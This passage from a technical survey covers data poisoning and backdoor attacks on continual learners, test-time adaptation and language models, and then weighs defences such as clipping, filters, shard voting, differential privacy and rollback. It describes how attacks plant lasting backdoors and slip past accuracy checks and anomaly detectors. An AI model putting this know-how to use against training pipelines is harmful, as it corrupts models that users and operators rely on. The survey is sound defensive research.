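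Hu and Duan attribute this to the lack of a penalty, which leaves the replay model free to follow the attacker's noise. Another possible cause is that the replay method updates its memory after every task, so when every task is poisoned, the stored examples may be poisoned too. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a learner with both replay and a penalty, or one whose memory stayed clean.

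Hu and Duan's paper has no theorem covering replay, which they leave to future work. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) describes replay as simple and effective when memory is plentiful, but it studies forgetting, not poisoning. The comparison suggests that stored examples help an operator only to the extent that the attacker hasn't already poisoned them. A memory collected before deployment and kept fixed would meet that condition, but it would gradually go out of date.

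## What poisoned streams have done to neural networks in experiments

Hu and Duan's attacker could change the data in 10 of 100 tasks. Pawlak and colleagues let their attacker change the data in only one, without access to the model or knowledge of the earlier and later tasks. Such an attacker is roughly in the position of someone who sells one batch of images to a company that trains on batches from many suppliers.

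### One task of blurred images

The attacker applies an ordinary image corruption, such as a blur, to the images and leaves every label correct. One version of the attack corrupts every class in the task, and another corrupts only half of them. The experiments attacked small convolutional networks that learned the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 a few at a time without storing earlier images. Some networks used EWC, and others used learning without forgetting (LwF), which keeps a copy of the old model and penalises the new one when its outputs on the new images differ from the copy's.

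The table gives final accuracy on clean test images from all classes. The first row is for an ordinary network trained on all the data at once.

| Learner and dataset | No attack | All classes in one task blurred | Half the classes in one task blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 74.9% | 83.8% |
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 57.8% | 46.0% |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | 48.8% | 39.1% | 39.9% |
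| EWC, CIFAR-10 | 18.2% | 18.6% | 14.8% |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | 32.9% | 31.8% |

The network that saw all the data at once lost accuracy only on the poisoned classes, but with LwF the damage spread to the other tasks. When half the classes in the third CIFAR-10 task were blurred, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 43.8% on the two earlier tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the two later ones. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the network learns to tell the classes apart by the blur, and that this shortcut interferes with later learning.

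The small drops in accuracy for EWC don't show that it is robust. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was only 18.2% without an attack, and guessing would give 10%, so it had little room to fall.

Blurring half the classes of one CIFAR-100 task affects 5% of the whole dataset, but the attacker has to blur nearly every image in those classes. Blurring only 80% of those images, or 4% of the dataset, was much less effective. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies all the examples of a class, and would be hard for someone who contributes a few images among many.

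When Pawlak and colleagues raised the LwF penalty from 1 to 10, the loss from poisoning shrank from 12.6 to 7.4 percentage points on later tasks but grew from 3.1 to 7.1 on earlier ones. This is probably because a model with a stronger penalty remembers more of its earlier tasks, and so has more performance on them to lose.

Replaying images from a memory of 2,000 protected the other tasks, whose accuracy hardly changed, but the model still failed on the poisoned classes. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this protection depends on the stored images being clean, which is guaranteed here only because the attacker can poison just one task.

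### Detecting a poisoned task

An operator would normally check accuracy on images set aside from each new task. If the supplier has blurred the whole task, those images are blurred too, and the model does reasonably well on them. The large drop in accuracy appears only on clean test images, which the operator doesn't have.

Pawlak and colleagues propose detecting poisoned tasks by how much the network's average internal activations change during training, rather than by accuracy. This change accumulates through the layers, more steeply when the task is poisoned. The operator trains several times on one trusted early task and uses the steepest accumulation as a threshold. If a later task exceeds the threshold, the operator restores the weights from before that task and skips it.

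With this threshold the check caught 80% of the tasks with every class blurred and 60% of those with half the classes blurred. It also rejected about one clean task in 45. Pawlak and colleagues write that 8% of the tasks in the test were poisoned, but their accuracy figures match 20 poisoned tasks out of 65, which is 31%. The share of poisoned tasks affects how far an operator can trust an alarm. For the attack on half the classes, 1 alarm in 13 was false in the test. If only 8% of tasks were poisoned, about 3 in 10 alarms would be false.

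The check also needs a trusted first task. Poisoning that task did the most lasting damage, though an operator usually has more control over it than over later tasks.

### Making a network forget on purpose

An attacker who can see the model can choose changes that do more harm than a blur. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who has the current model and the data for the next task, and who wants the model to forget all earlier tasks. The attacker doesn't have the earlier data or know which method the operator uses to prevent forgetting. They reconstruct rough substitutes for the earlier data from the model itself, and on CIFAR-100 these worked about as well as the real data would have.

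The victims were five learners that penalise changes to important weights, including EWC. The attacker could change every pixel of every image in the last task by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, or by up to 0.3. Forgetting is the average number of percentage points that the model loses on earlier tasks. For EWC on CIFAR-100 the results were:

| Last task | Forgetting, changes up to 0.1 | Accuracy on last task | Forgetting, changes up to 0.3 | Accuracy on last task |
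|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.2 | 68.3% | 5.2 | 68.3% |
| Random noise | 5.1 | 67.0% | 12.2 | 57.5% |
| "Cautious" attack | 9.5 | 58.8% | 24.7 | 42.2% |
| "Reckless" attack | 12.6 | 51.0% | 29.1 | 25.5% |

The reckless attacker tries only to cause forgetting, while the cautious one also tries to keep accuracy on the new task high in case the operator is watching it. With changes of 0.3, even random noise more than doubles the forgetting, so the columns for 0.1 are better evidence of what a careful attacker can do.

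The cautious attack was not very well hidden. Abbasi and colleagues tested the five learners on three datasets. With changes of up to 0.1, accuracy on the new task fell by at least 5 points in 13 of the 15 cases, and by almost 40 in one. An operator with clean examples of the new task would probably notice, if they knew what accuracy to expect. One of the two exceptions was the learner RWALK on the largest dataset, where the attack lowered accuracy on the new task by less than 2 points but raised forgetting from 14.1 to 25.9 points.

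A stiffer penalty was a poor defence. It reduced the forgetting only slightly, and made the model worse overall.

Abbasi and colleagues also attacked the model at different points in a sequence of 20 tasks. Poisoning the 10th task, a tenth of the data so far, caused 17.5 points of forgetting, while poisoning the 20th, a twentieth of the data, caused 14.0. The poisoned share fell by half, but the damage fell by only a fifth. For this learner, the size of the latest task mattered more than its share of all the data the model had seen, as one would expect when the learner keeps no old data.

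### Blocking what comes next

Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, designed attacks to impair later tasks, which Pawlak's blurred images did only incidentally. They tested the attacks on three learners: iCaRL, ER-ACE (which also replays stored examples) and DER (which adds a new feature extractor for every task and freezes the old ones). Each task was a single class from MNIST or CIFAR-10.

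Two of their six attacks replace an entire class. In one, the attacker gives all the images in a task the label of a later class. For example, the model learns pictures of the digit 2 under the label 9 before it sees a real 9. This lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62 points on MNIST and up to 40 on CIFAR-10. In the other, the attacker keeps the labels but replaces the images with ones from the later class. On CIFAR-10, this mainly increased forgetting, by up to about 25 points.

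Neither attack requires access to the model, but the attacker must control all the data for a class and know which class is coming. Anyone who looked at the images would also see that they showed the wrong digit. Replay didn't prevent the damage in iCaRL or ER-ACE, probably because both methods stored the mislabelled images in memory.

The other four attacks make small changes to the images and need a copy of the model. Two of them poison the task that the attacker wants to block, and accuracy on that class usually fell to near zero. The remaining two poison the task before it, which is the more worrying case because the blocked task itself stays clean. Their results were mixed:

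- When the changes pulled the two classes together, DER was unaffected, ER-ACE got slightly worse on five of eight tasks, and iCaRL improved on five of eight.
- When the changes pushed them apart, DER got worse on four of eight tasks, while ER-ACE and iCaRL mostly stayed the same. The losses reached about 10 points, and a few tasks improved markedly.

Kluss and Bunzel conclude that continual learners are highly vulnerable. Their results support this for attackers who control whole classes, but give little evidence that an attacker can subtly sabotage a future task. They describe the changes to the images as hard to see, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, their limit allows an average change of about 0.11 per value, slightly more than Abbasi's smaller limit. They tested no defences.

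### Backdoors and later training

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three existing kinds of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks, then continued training with LwF on clean data. As the model learned new tasks, its attention shifted from the trigger to the object in the picture, and the backdoors weakened. Averaged over the five tasks, they still worked on 73% to 75% of inputs that contained the trigger, so the paper's description of existing attacks as "ineffective" in continual learning is too strong.

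Researchers have built backdoors that last by storing them in the weights that matter most to the first task, because later training changes those least. In one test, these weights changed by 0.05 on average over the following tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen weights. A backdoor stored in random weights failed as soon as the second task began.

Across six learners, two networks and three image datasets, the lasting backdoor worked on at least 82% of triggered inputs and usually on more than 90%. Average accuracy on clean images fell by about 5 points or less. The attack also worked on a version of BERT that learned to sort newsgroup posts in ten tasks. Adding a baseball player's name to a hockey post made the model label it as baseball, and this still worked 85% of the time after the last task.

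Guo and colleagues tested two defences, after adapting the attack to each:

| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 83% |
| SentiNet, which looks for image regions that determine the answer | 89.5% | 81% |
| I-BAU, which retrains the model against likely triggers | 88% | 79% |

However, this attacker does more than poison data. One version tampers with the code that computes the loss, and the other controls the whole training process for one task. Both are realistic threats to a company that downloads pretrained weights or training code from strangers. The result for ordinary backdoors, which faded, is more relevant to a company that runs its own code on strangers' data.

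Still, the mechanism is a reason to be cautious about penalties such as EWC's, which would also preserve a backdoor stored in the weights they protect.

### Normal accuracy until the last batch

The attacks described so far poison a task and then stop. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied an adaptive attacker who sees the model at every step. For up to 1,000 updates, the attacker makes small changes to the incoming images that leave accuracy almost intact but make the model increasingly sensitive to one particular batch, which then triggers a collapse in accuracy. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that spreading the effect over many steps lets the attacker avoid conspicuous changes to any one example.

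The paper's best-known result is a fall in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% in a single update. This comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send back gradients instead of data. The attacker altered the gradients directly. An attacker who can only change images did much less damage:

| Attack, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 | Accuracy before the last batch | Accuracy after it |
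|---|---|---|
| Poisoned last batch only | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Preparation, then a poisoned last batch | 81.2% | 70.1% |

The drop was about 12 points in a few variants, but some of these also raised the momentum setting of the victim's optimiser, which an attacker who only supplies data couldn't do. When the attacker could alter only 10% of each batch, the largest drop was about 6 points.

Pang and colleagues tested gradient clipping in the federated setting. Clipping gradients to a length of 10 barely helped, leaving accuracy after the last batch between 21% and 34%, depending on the strength of the attack. Accuracy was 62% to 74% with a limit of 1 and 77% to 83% with a limit of 0.1, but tighter clipping also slowed ordinary training. They also tried four anomaly detectors on the image attack, and these separated the prepared images from clean ones less well than they separated images from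 a conventional attack.

Pang and colleagues measured accuracy right after the damaging step, so these figures don't show how quickly clean training would repair the model. An operator who tests every version before release would see the collapse before users did and could restore the previous weights. The attack is most dangerous to a system that uses each update immediately.

### Models that adapt while they make predictions

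In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on the unlabeled inputs that users send, so that it can cope with conditions it wasn't trained for, such as fog in camera images. A common method adjusts the weights slightly to make the model more confident in its own predictions. Anyone who can send an input can therefore influence the model that everyone else uses.

Early experiments suggested that these methods were easy to poison. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that those experiments gave the attacker too much information. An attack called DIA, for instance, used the current weights and the other users' inputs in the same batch. Some models normalise each input using the average of its batch, so a poisoned input can change the predictions for its neighbours without any lasting change to the weights. Results from an attack tuned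 to particular neighbours may therefore reflect this temporary effect and be weak evidence that the model has learned anything harmful.

Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the starting weights, which is plausible when a company builds on a public model. The attacker supplies only part of the stream and sees only the model's answers to their own queries. The model changes with every query, so they can't probe it repeatedly as in a normal attack. Instead, they train a copy of the starting model to imitate the answers they receive. Attacks prepared on this copy worked about as well as those prepared with the real weights, so keeping the current weights secret gave little protection.

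Under these conditions Su and colleagues found that adaptation methods were more robust than earlier work had suggested, although their own attack did more harm than the earlier ones. They also looked for features that made some methods harder to poison, and found four:

- skipping inputs on which the model is unsure
- training on several altered versions of each input
- using a moving average of the weights
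- resetting randomly chosen weights to their starting values

An attacker can get around the first of these defenses by sending inputs that the model classifies confidently but wrongly. Mathematically, a moving average slows a persistent attacker but doesn't limit how far they get. Random resets pull the model back, much as restoring saved weights does, but they also erase some of what it has learned from honest users.

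### Language models and user feedback

For language models, the most important result is still Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested.

This is a problem for safety evidence expressed as a share of the data. Suppose an operator tests the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, and finds that 100 poisoned documents, about 0.0014% of its training text, have no effect. If the operator then treats 0.0014% as a safe share for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on far more text, the limit allows about 2,200 documents, nearly nine times as many as the attack needed.

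A certificate that limits the number of poisoned examples in each batch has the opposite problem. If 250 poisoned documents land at random in a run of 100,000 batches, a limit of two per batch would almost certainly cover them, but it would also allow 200,000 poisoned documents, so the bound would be much looser than necessary. A certificate for this attack should limit the total number of poisoned documents over the whole run. The exact solvers can do that, but only for very small models.

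When a model learns from its users' reactions, an attacker can control ratings as well as documents, unlike in Souly's study. None of the experiments described here attacked a full language model that kept updating from user feedback. The closest, Bose and colleagues' test on HelpSteer ratings, trained only a linear layer.

Cursor's autocomplete model, which learns from accepted and rejected suggestions, could differ from the laboratory systems. Its frequent releases leave less time to test each version. If an operator also judged new versions by how often users accept their suggestions, the accounts that poisoned the training feedback would influence the test too, as with Pawlak's blurred validation images. But a single account controls only a tiny share of the feedback from a very large number of users, whereas most of the attacks on image models needed control of a large part of a task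 or batch.

### What an accuracy check would have caught

The attacks differ widely in what they require, and in whether an operator who watches accuracy on incoming data would notice them.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the accuracy check would find |
|---|---|---|
| One blurred task | Nearly all the images of several classes | Little, because the check uses blurred images too |
| A relabelled class | All the data for one class, and knowledge of a later one | Little, for the same reason |
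| Forced forgetting | The current weights and the next task's data | Usually a drop, if the operator has clean examples |
| Lasting backdoor | Control of the training code or of one task's training | A small drop, easy to mistake for ordinary variation |
| Prepared collapse | The current weights at every step, and much of the data | Nothing alarming until the last batch |
| Poisoned adaptation | The starting weights and answers to the attacker's own queries | No accuracy at all, since the inputs have no labels |
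| Backdoor in a language model | About 250 documents in the training text | Normal text unless the trigger appears |

The blurred-task, poisoned-adaptation and 250-document attacks seem the most realistic, because each requires only data an attacker could plausibly supply and, at most, a public model. An accuracy check on incoming data would miss all three. The attacks that did the most damage to continual learners in a single task usually needed the model's weights or a whole class of data.

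A fixed set of clean, labelled test examples from every earlier task would catch several of these attacks, including the blurred task and forced forgetting. The set can be small enough to store even when the operator can't keep the training data. The test set wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because only the attacker knows which trigger to include.

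## Update rules that limit drift by design

A fixed test set can reveal some kinds of damage after an update. An operator can also change the learner so that damage stays within a known limit whatever the attacker sends. This can work for neural networks because several such limits come from the training procedure and don't depend on the shape of the loss.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

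If an operator clips every gradient to length at most κ and uses a learning rate of α, one step moves the weights by at most ακ, and T steps move them by at most ακT. With α = 0.001, κ = 1 and 10,000 steps, the limit is 10. A clean run could have moved 10 in the opposite direction, so the drift between the poisoned and clean weights can reach 20. The bound holds even if the attacker writes every example, but it grows with every training step.

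The bound applies to plain gradient steps. Many developers train networks with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, which largely cancels the effect of clipping. To limit drift in the same way, they would have to clip the update itself.

Projection keeps the weights within a fixed distance R of a trusted earlier version, however many updates the model makes. After each step, the operator checks whether the weights are farther than R from that version and, if so, moves them back to the nearest point at distance R.

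Both methods restrict learning from clean data as much as they restrict poisoning. With the settings above, clean data need at least 10,000 steps to move the weights by 10. With projection at R = 1, a model whose best weights are 3 away never reaches them. If an operator re-centred the limit on the current weights every month, a persistent attacker could move the model by R every month, much as Kloft and Laskov's attacker dragged the anomaly detector.

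Clipping each example's gradient separately limits drift more when clean data pull the model back. Suppose the clean examples in a running average are all 0, and an attacker controls a share ε of the stream. Without clipping, the attacker can push the estimate arbitrarily far by sending large enough values. With clipping at κ, and ε below one half, the estimate settles on average at κ × ε/(1 − ε), the same formula as the anomaly detector's ceiling. In a neural network, clean gradients may not pull the model back, and then only the weaker bound of ακT applies.

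The same limit on the weights can allow very different outputs, depending on where training starts. Suppose projection keeps the weights of the factored network f = abx within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from their starting values. For x = 1, the output stays between about 0.42 and 1.83 when training starts from a = b = 1, but can be anywhere from about −4 to 6 when it starts from a = 10 and b = 0.1.

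If an update rule keeps each weight within r of its trusted value, the permitted weights form a box. The interval calculation that Abstract Gradient Training runs on its final box can then find the predictions that hold everywhere inside this one. No attack can change those predictions, whatever its size or length. However, r may have to be tiny. In the earlier chain of 100 layers, a limit of 0.02 per weight still lets the output for an input of 1 range from 0.13 to 7.2.

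### Filtering examples before they reach the model

A filter leaves the update rule alone and limits which examples it receives. Wang and colleagues analysed four filters in 2019 for a logistic-regression classifier that takes one gradient step on each accepted example:

- A norm filter rejects inputs longer than a set length.
- A labelling rule lets the attacker supply inputs, but a trusted labeller adds the labels.
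- A centroid filter rejects examples too far from the average of their class.
- A slab filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line that joins the two class averages.

The centroid and slab filters take their averages from clean data that the attacker can't change. All four also limit the length of the input.

With labels y of +1 and −1, each update adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights. An attacker can therefore reach a target model only by adding up positive multiples of permitted vectors yx. The norm filter permits short vectors in every direction, so it never makes a target unreachable. The number of poisoned examples needed grows only logarithmically with the precision the attacker wants.

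The slab filter can make targets unreachable. Suppose there is one input feature and the class averages are +1 and −1. If the filter accepts inputs within 0.5 of their class average, every permitted example raises the weight, and no attack can turn it negative. If it accepts inputs within 1.5, the attacker can lower the weight by sending x = −0.5 with the label +1. The centroid filter fails for the same reason when its threshold exceeds the distance from zero to either class average.

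Wang and colleagues tested the norm, centroid and slab filters on tumour records, film reviews, and images of digits and fashion items. The attacker added 80 to 200 examples at the end of the stream and tried to reverse the clean model. The slab filter was the strongest and could block the attack while accepting 70% to 80% of clean examples. An attack that Koh and colleagues designed to defeat filters on fixed datasets did poorly because it ignored the order of the stream.

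In another test, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions. Thresholds that accepted 70% or 90% of clean examples usually gave the lowest error. Stricter thresholds slowed learning too much, and looser ones let the poisoned examples through.

The difficulty of the task also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that a 10% attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples when the task has one feature and inputs of +1 or −1. They also construct a task with 10,000 features, only one of which appears in each clean example. In this task, the same attacker has a probability above 99% of being able to cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Each clean example teaches the model about one weight, while a poisoned example of the same length can change all 10,000 slightly, making the total change 100 times as large.

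These results cover linear classifiers, and the slab filter restricts only one direction. On the digit images, which have 784 features, only the norm limit constrains the other 783 directions. Wang and colleagues left neural networks, backdoors and attacks on single inputs to future work. The anomaly detectors that Pang and colleagues tried on neural networks worked less well against slowly prepared poison. A filter based on fixed averages will also reject honest data once the classes change.

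### Voting between models trained on separate data

Another approach is to limit how many models the poison can reach once it gets through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k shards, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. A fixed function of each example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines its shard, so adding an example doesn't move any other example to a different shard.

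Each inserted or removed example affects one model and changes at most one vote. The worst change takes a vote from the winning class and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2. The prediction is therefore safe against

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2

insertions or removals, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the gap has to be reduced by 1 before halving.

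Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for one class and 20 for another. The gap is 50 votes, so the prediction survives up to 25 insertions, or 24 if the runner-up wins ties. Replacing an example can affect two shards, because it removes one example and inserts another, so the prediction survives only 12 replacements. This guarantee holds for any kind of model, as long as each one depends only on its own shard and a fixed random seed.

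The certified number can never exceed k/2, so stronger guarantees need more shards, which leaves less data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on handwritten digits, photographs and traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half the test images still had a correct and certified prediction.

| Dataset | Models | Training examples per model, on average | Accuracy without attack | Certified insertions or removals |
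|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, adding models made the guarantee worse because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree. If the attacker can change only labels, all the models can share features learned from the unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, this version kept 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half the test images against 392 label flips.

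Much better results may not be possible in general. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to answer correctly, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples among N. The paper also shows that, if this is true, shard voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided its models learn from as little data as possible.

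Shard voting also works on a stream, with each model learning from its own shard. An inserted example shifts later batches only within its shard. But with a fixed number of shards, the guarantee covers a fixed number of poisoned examples. If the attacker controls 1% of the stream and there are 100 shards, 5,000 examples contain about 50 poisoned ones, enough to overturn a unanimous vote.

Voting among models trained on separate shards is probably impractical for language models. Certifying against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would take at least 500 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text. The guarantee also fails if users react to the model's answers, because a poisoned vote can then change the feedback from honest users that goes to every shard.

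### Voting by date

An attacker who creates accounts cheaply can exceed any limit on the number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attacker's time instead. They use two measures:

- Earliness is how long before the present the attack began.
- Duration is the time between its first and last poisoned examples.

One defence trains one model per period, such as a month, on data from the latest n periods. The latest k models then vote. An attack that began τ periods ago can affect only the latest τ models, however many examples it poisons. An attack that lasted τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models in a row, because each model uses n periods of data.

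If 24 monthly models would all agree without poisoning, and each month's data trains only one model (n = 1), an attack that began 11 months ago can change at most 11 votes, and the other 13 still win. If each month's data trains 12 models (n = 12), a single poisoned month can affect 12 votes, which is half the total.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines that HuffPost published from 2012 to 2017. Models sorted each headline into one of 41 categories, using only data from earlier months. A model trained on the latest month alone was right 54.1% of the time. With n = 1 and k = 24, voting lost little accuracy and certified a sizeable share of predictions against attacks that had started no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted no more than 6 to 9 months.

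Running this method can take little compute, because the operator trains one new model per period and keeps the old ones. In the test, all the models shared a pretrained text network and differed only in a final linear layer, so voting added little computation. However, the certificate doesn't cover poison in the shared network.

The certificate depends on trustworthy timestamps. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker can't give an example a date from before the attack began. An operator who records when each example arrives can enforce this. Dates supplied by other websites are less safe, because someone who can backdate a page can place poison in old periods. The certificate does account for an attacker who chooses when to post, or who blocks a clean example and submits it again later.

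The vote delays honest changes as much as poisoned ones. If the right answer changes after all 24 models have learned the old one, the new answer needs votes from at least 12 monthly models to win. Data also becomes outdated faster in some subjects than in others. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on 12 months of headlines instead of one month, its accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news but rose from 52.3% to 62.3% on travel.

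Time-based voting places no limit on an attacker who has been active for longer than the certified time. It therefore works better against short campaigns than against an attacker who permanently controls 1% of a platform's accounts.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy guarantees that a randomised training procedure barely depends on any one training example. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose data a model uses. A procedure is ε-private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. This bound makes it hard to tell from the model whether an example was in the data, and it also limits how much an attacker can change the model by altering that example.

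Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on poisoning. An attacker who alters k examples can change the dataset one example at a time, and each change multiplies probabilities by at most e^ε. For any measure of harm that is never negative,

average harm with k poisoned examples ≤ e^(kε) × average harm on clean data.

With ε = 1 and k = 5, the factor is about 148. If the clean model fails on a given input with probability 0.1%, the attacker can raise this to at most 14.8%. If the clean probability is 1%, the bound is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

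Practical methods usually meet a weaker condition, which allows an extra probability δ on top of the factor. The allowance grows too. For k examples, *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001:

| Poisoned examples | Factor on clean probability | Extra probability |
|---|---|---|
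| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.13 |
| 13 | 442,413 | Above 1 |

By 13 poisoned examples, this bound is useless even if the clean model never fails.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners. On a synthetic dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, altering 10 points had little effect, and the attacks improved as the number rose from 20 to 100. On a dataset of 1,598 wines with ε = 1, altering 100 of them raised the predicted quality of a poor wine. The attacks had much less effect than the theoretical bound allows, and Ma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the attacks were weak or the bound was loose.

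On a stream, the privacy guarantee can weaken in two ways. If training reuses an example, through repeated passes or replay, each use weakens the guarantee. If each example contributes to only one update, later updates don't weaken its protection, but the number of poisoned examples, k, still grows when the attacker controls a constant share of the stream. With ε = 0.1 and 1% of examples poisoned, 10,000 examples contain about 100 poisoned ones, and the factor e^(kε) is again about 22,026.

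Differential privacy has one advantage over shard voting for models that learn from their users, because its bound covers feedback that changes in response to the poison. Suppose each example contributes to only one update and each update is ε-private. Each poisoned step then changes the probability of any sequence of models by at most a factor of e^ε. Other steps add nothing to this factor, because honest users respond to a given model in the same way whether or not the stream was poisoned. The bound also covers adaptive attackers.

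Private updates increase the model's error. For example, a running average with η = 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.0526 when clean examples are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Making each update ε-private at ε = 1 with a standard method that adds random noise raises the error to about 0.47. Averaging 100 examples before each update reduces the error from the noise to about 0.00004, but the model then updates only once per 100 examples.

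The standard method for neural networks clips each example's gradient, adds random noise to the sum and uses the result to update the weights. Because the noise affects every weight, its total length in a network with a million weights is about 1,000 times its typical size in one weight, so useful training needs very large batches.

The bound of Ma and colleagues limits an average over the random choices in training. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) contrasts such guarantees, which cover overall measures like accuracy, with shard voting, which gives each prediction its own guarantee. Newer methods can certify single predictions by training many private models and checking how strongly they agree. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tightens these certificates by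 tracking the whole trade-off between ε and δ. It also identifies a mistake in an earlier analysis, which hadn't allowed for several poisoned examples pushing the model further than one does. The certificates still weaken with each pass over the data, and training many models takes a lot of compute.

The same framework extends shard voting to backdoors by adding noise to the test input. Its certificates then cover an attacker who both poisons training data and makes a small change to the input.

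### Checking updates and rolling them back

Testing each new version before release would catch a sudden collapse like the one Pang and colleagues produced, but it can miss slower or narrower attacks.

Suppose the operator rejects any version whose accuracy is more than 1 point below the previous version's. If an attacker lowers accuracy by half a point per version, every version passes, and after 20 versions accuracy is 10 points lower. If the operator instead compared each version with a fixed, trusted one, the third version would be rejected. The operator would then need to keep the test set current, or the test would also reject versions that had correctly followed a change in the data.

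Tests also miss rare failures. If a model passes all 1,000 randomly chosen tests, the operator can be 95% confident only that it fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs. For a service with 400 million requests a day, that still allows up to about 1.2 million failures daily.

Checks on the updates themselves, such as the task-to-task check in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, can be run without knowing which behaviour the attacker wants, but they have the blind spots described earlier.

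Clipping and testing work better together. With a learning rate of 0.001, gradients clipped to length 1, and a test every 100 steps, the weights can move by at most 0.1 between tests, and a failure that the test can detect builds up for at most 100 steps.

Rolling back removes the poison from the weights only if the restored version predates the attack. If the operator releases daily and notices the problem after 30 versions, restoring a clean version discards a month of learning from legitimate data. Any poisoned examples left in a replay memory or training log can bring the damage back. An attacker who can deliberately make versions fail can also stop the model from learning at all.

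| Defence | Guarantee | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | Weights move at most ακT in T steps | The optimiser doesn't rescale the clipped gradient | The same speed limit on honest learning |
| Projection | Weights stay within R of a trusted version | The trusted version is clean | The model can't learn anything that needs a larger change |
| Slab filter | Some target models are unreachable, for linear classifiers | Clean data for the class averages, and classes that don't change | Lost clean examples, often 10% to 30% |
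| Shard voting | Each certified prediction survives a known number of poisoned examples | Honest data don't react to the model | Many models, each with little data |
| Time-based voting | Each certified prediction survives any amount of poison within a known period | Trustworthy timestamps and a clean shared network | Slow response to real changes |
| Differential privacy | Average harm grows at most e^(kε)-fold for k poisoned examples | Few poisoned examples, and little harm on clean data | Noise, which requires large batches |
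| Update checks and rollback | None for failures that the tests don't cover | A clean, current test set | Slower releases, and lost learning after each rollback |
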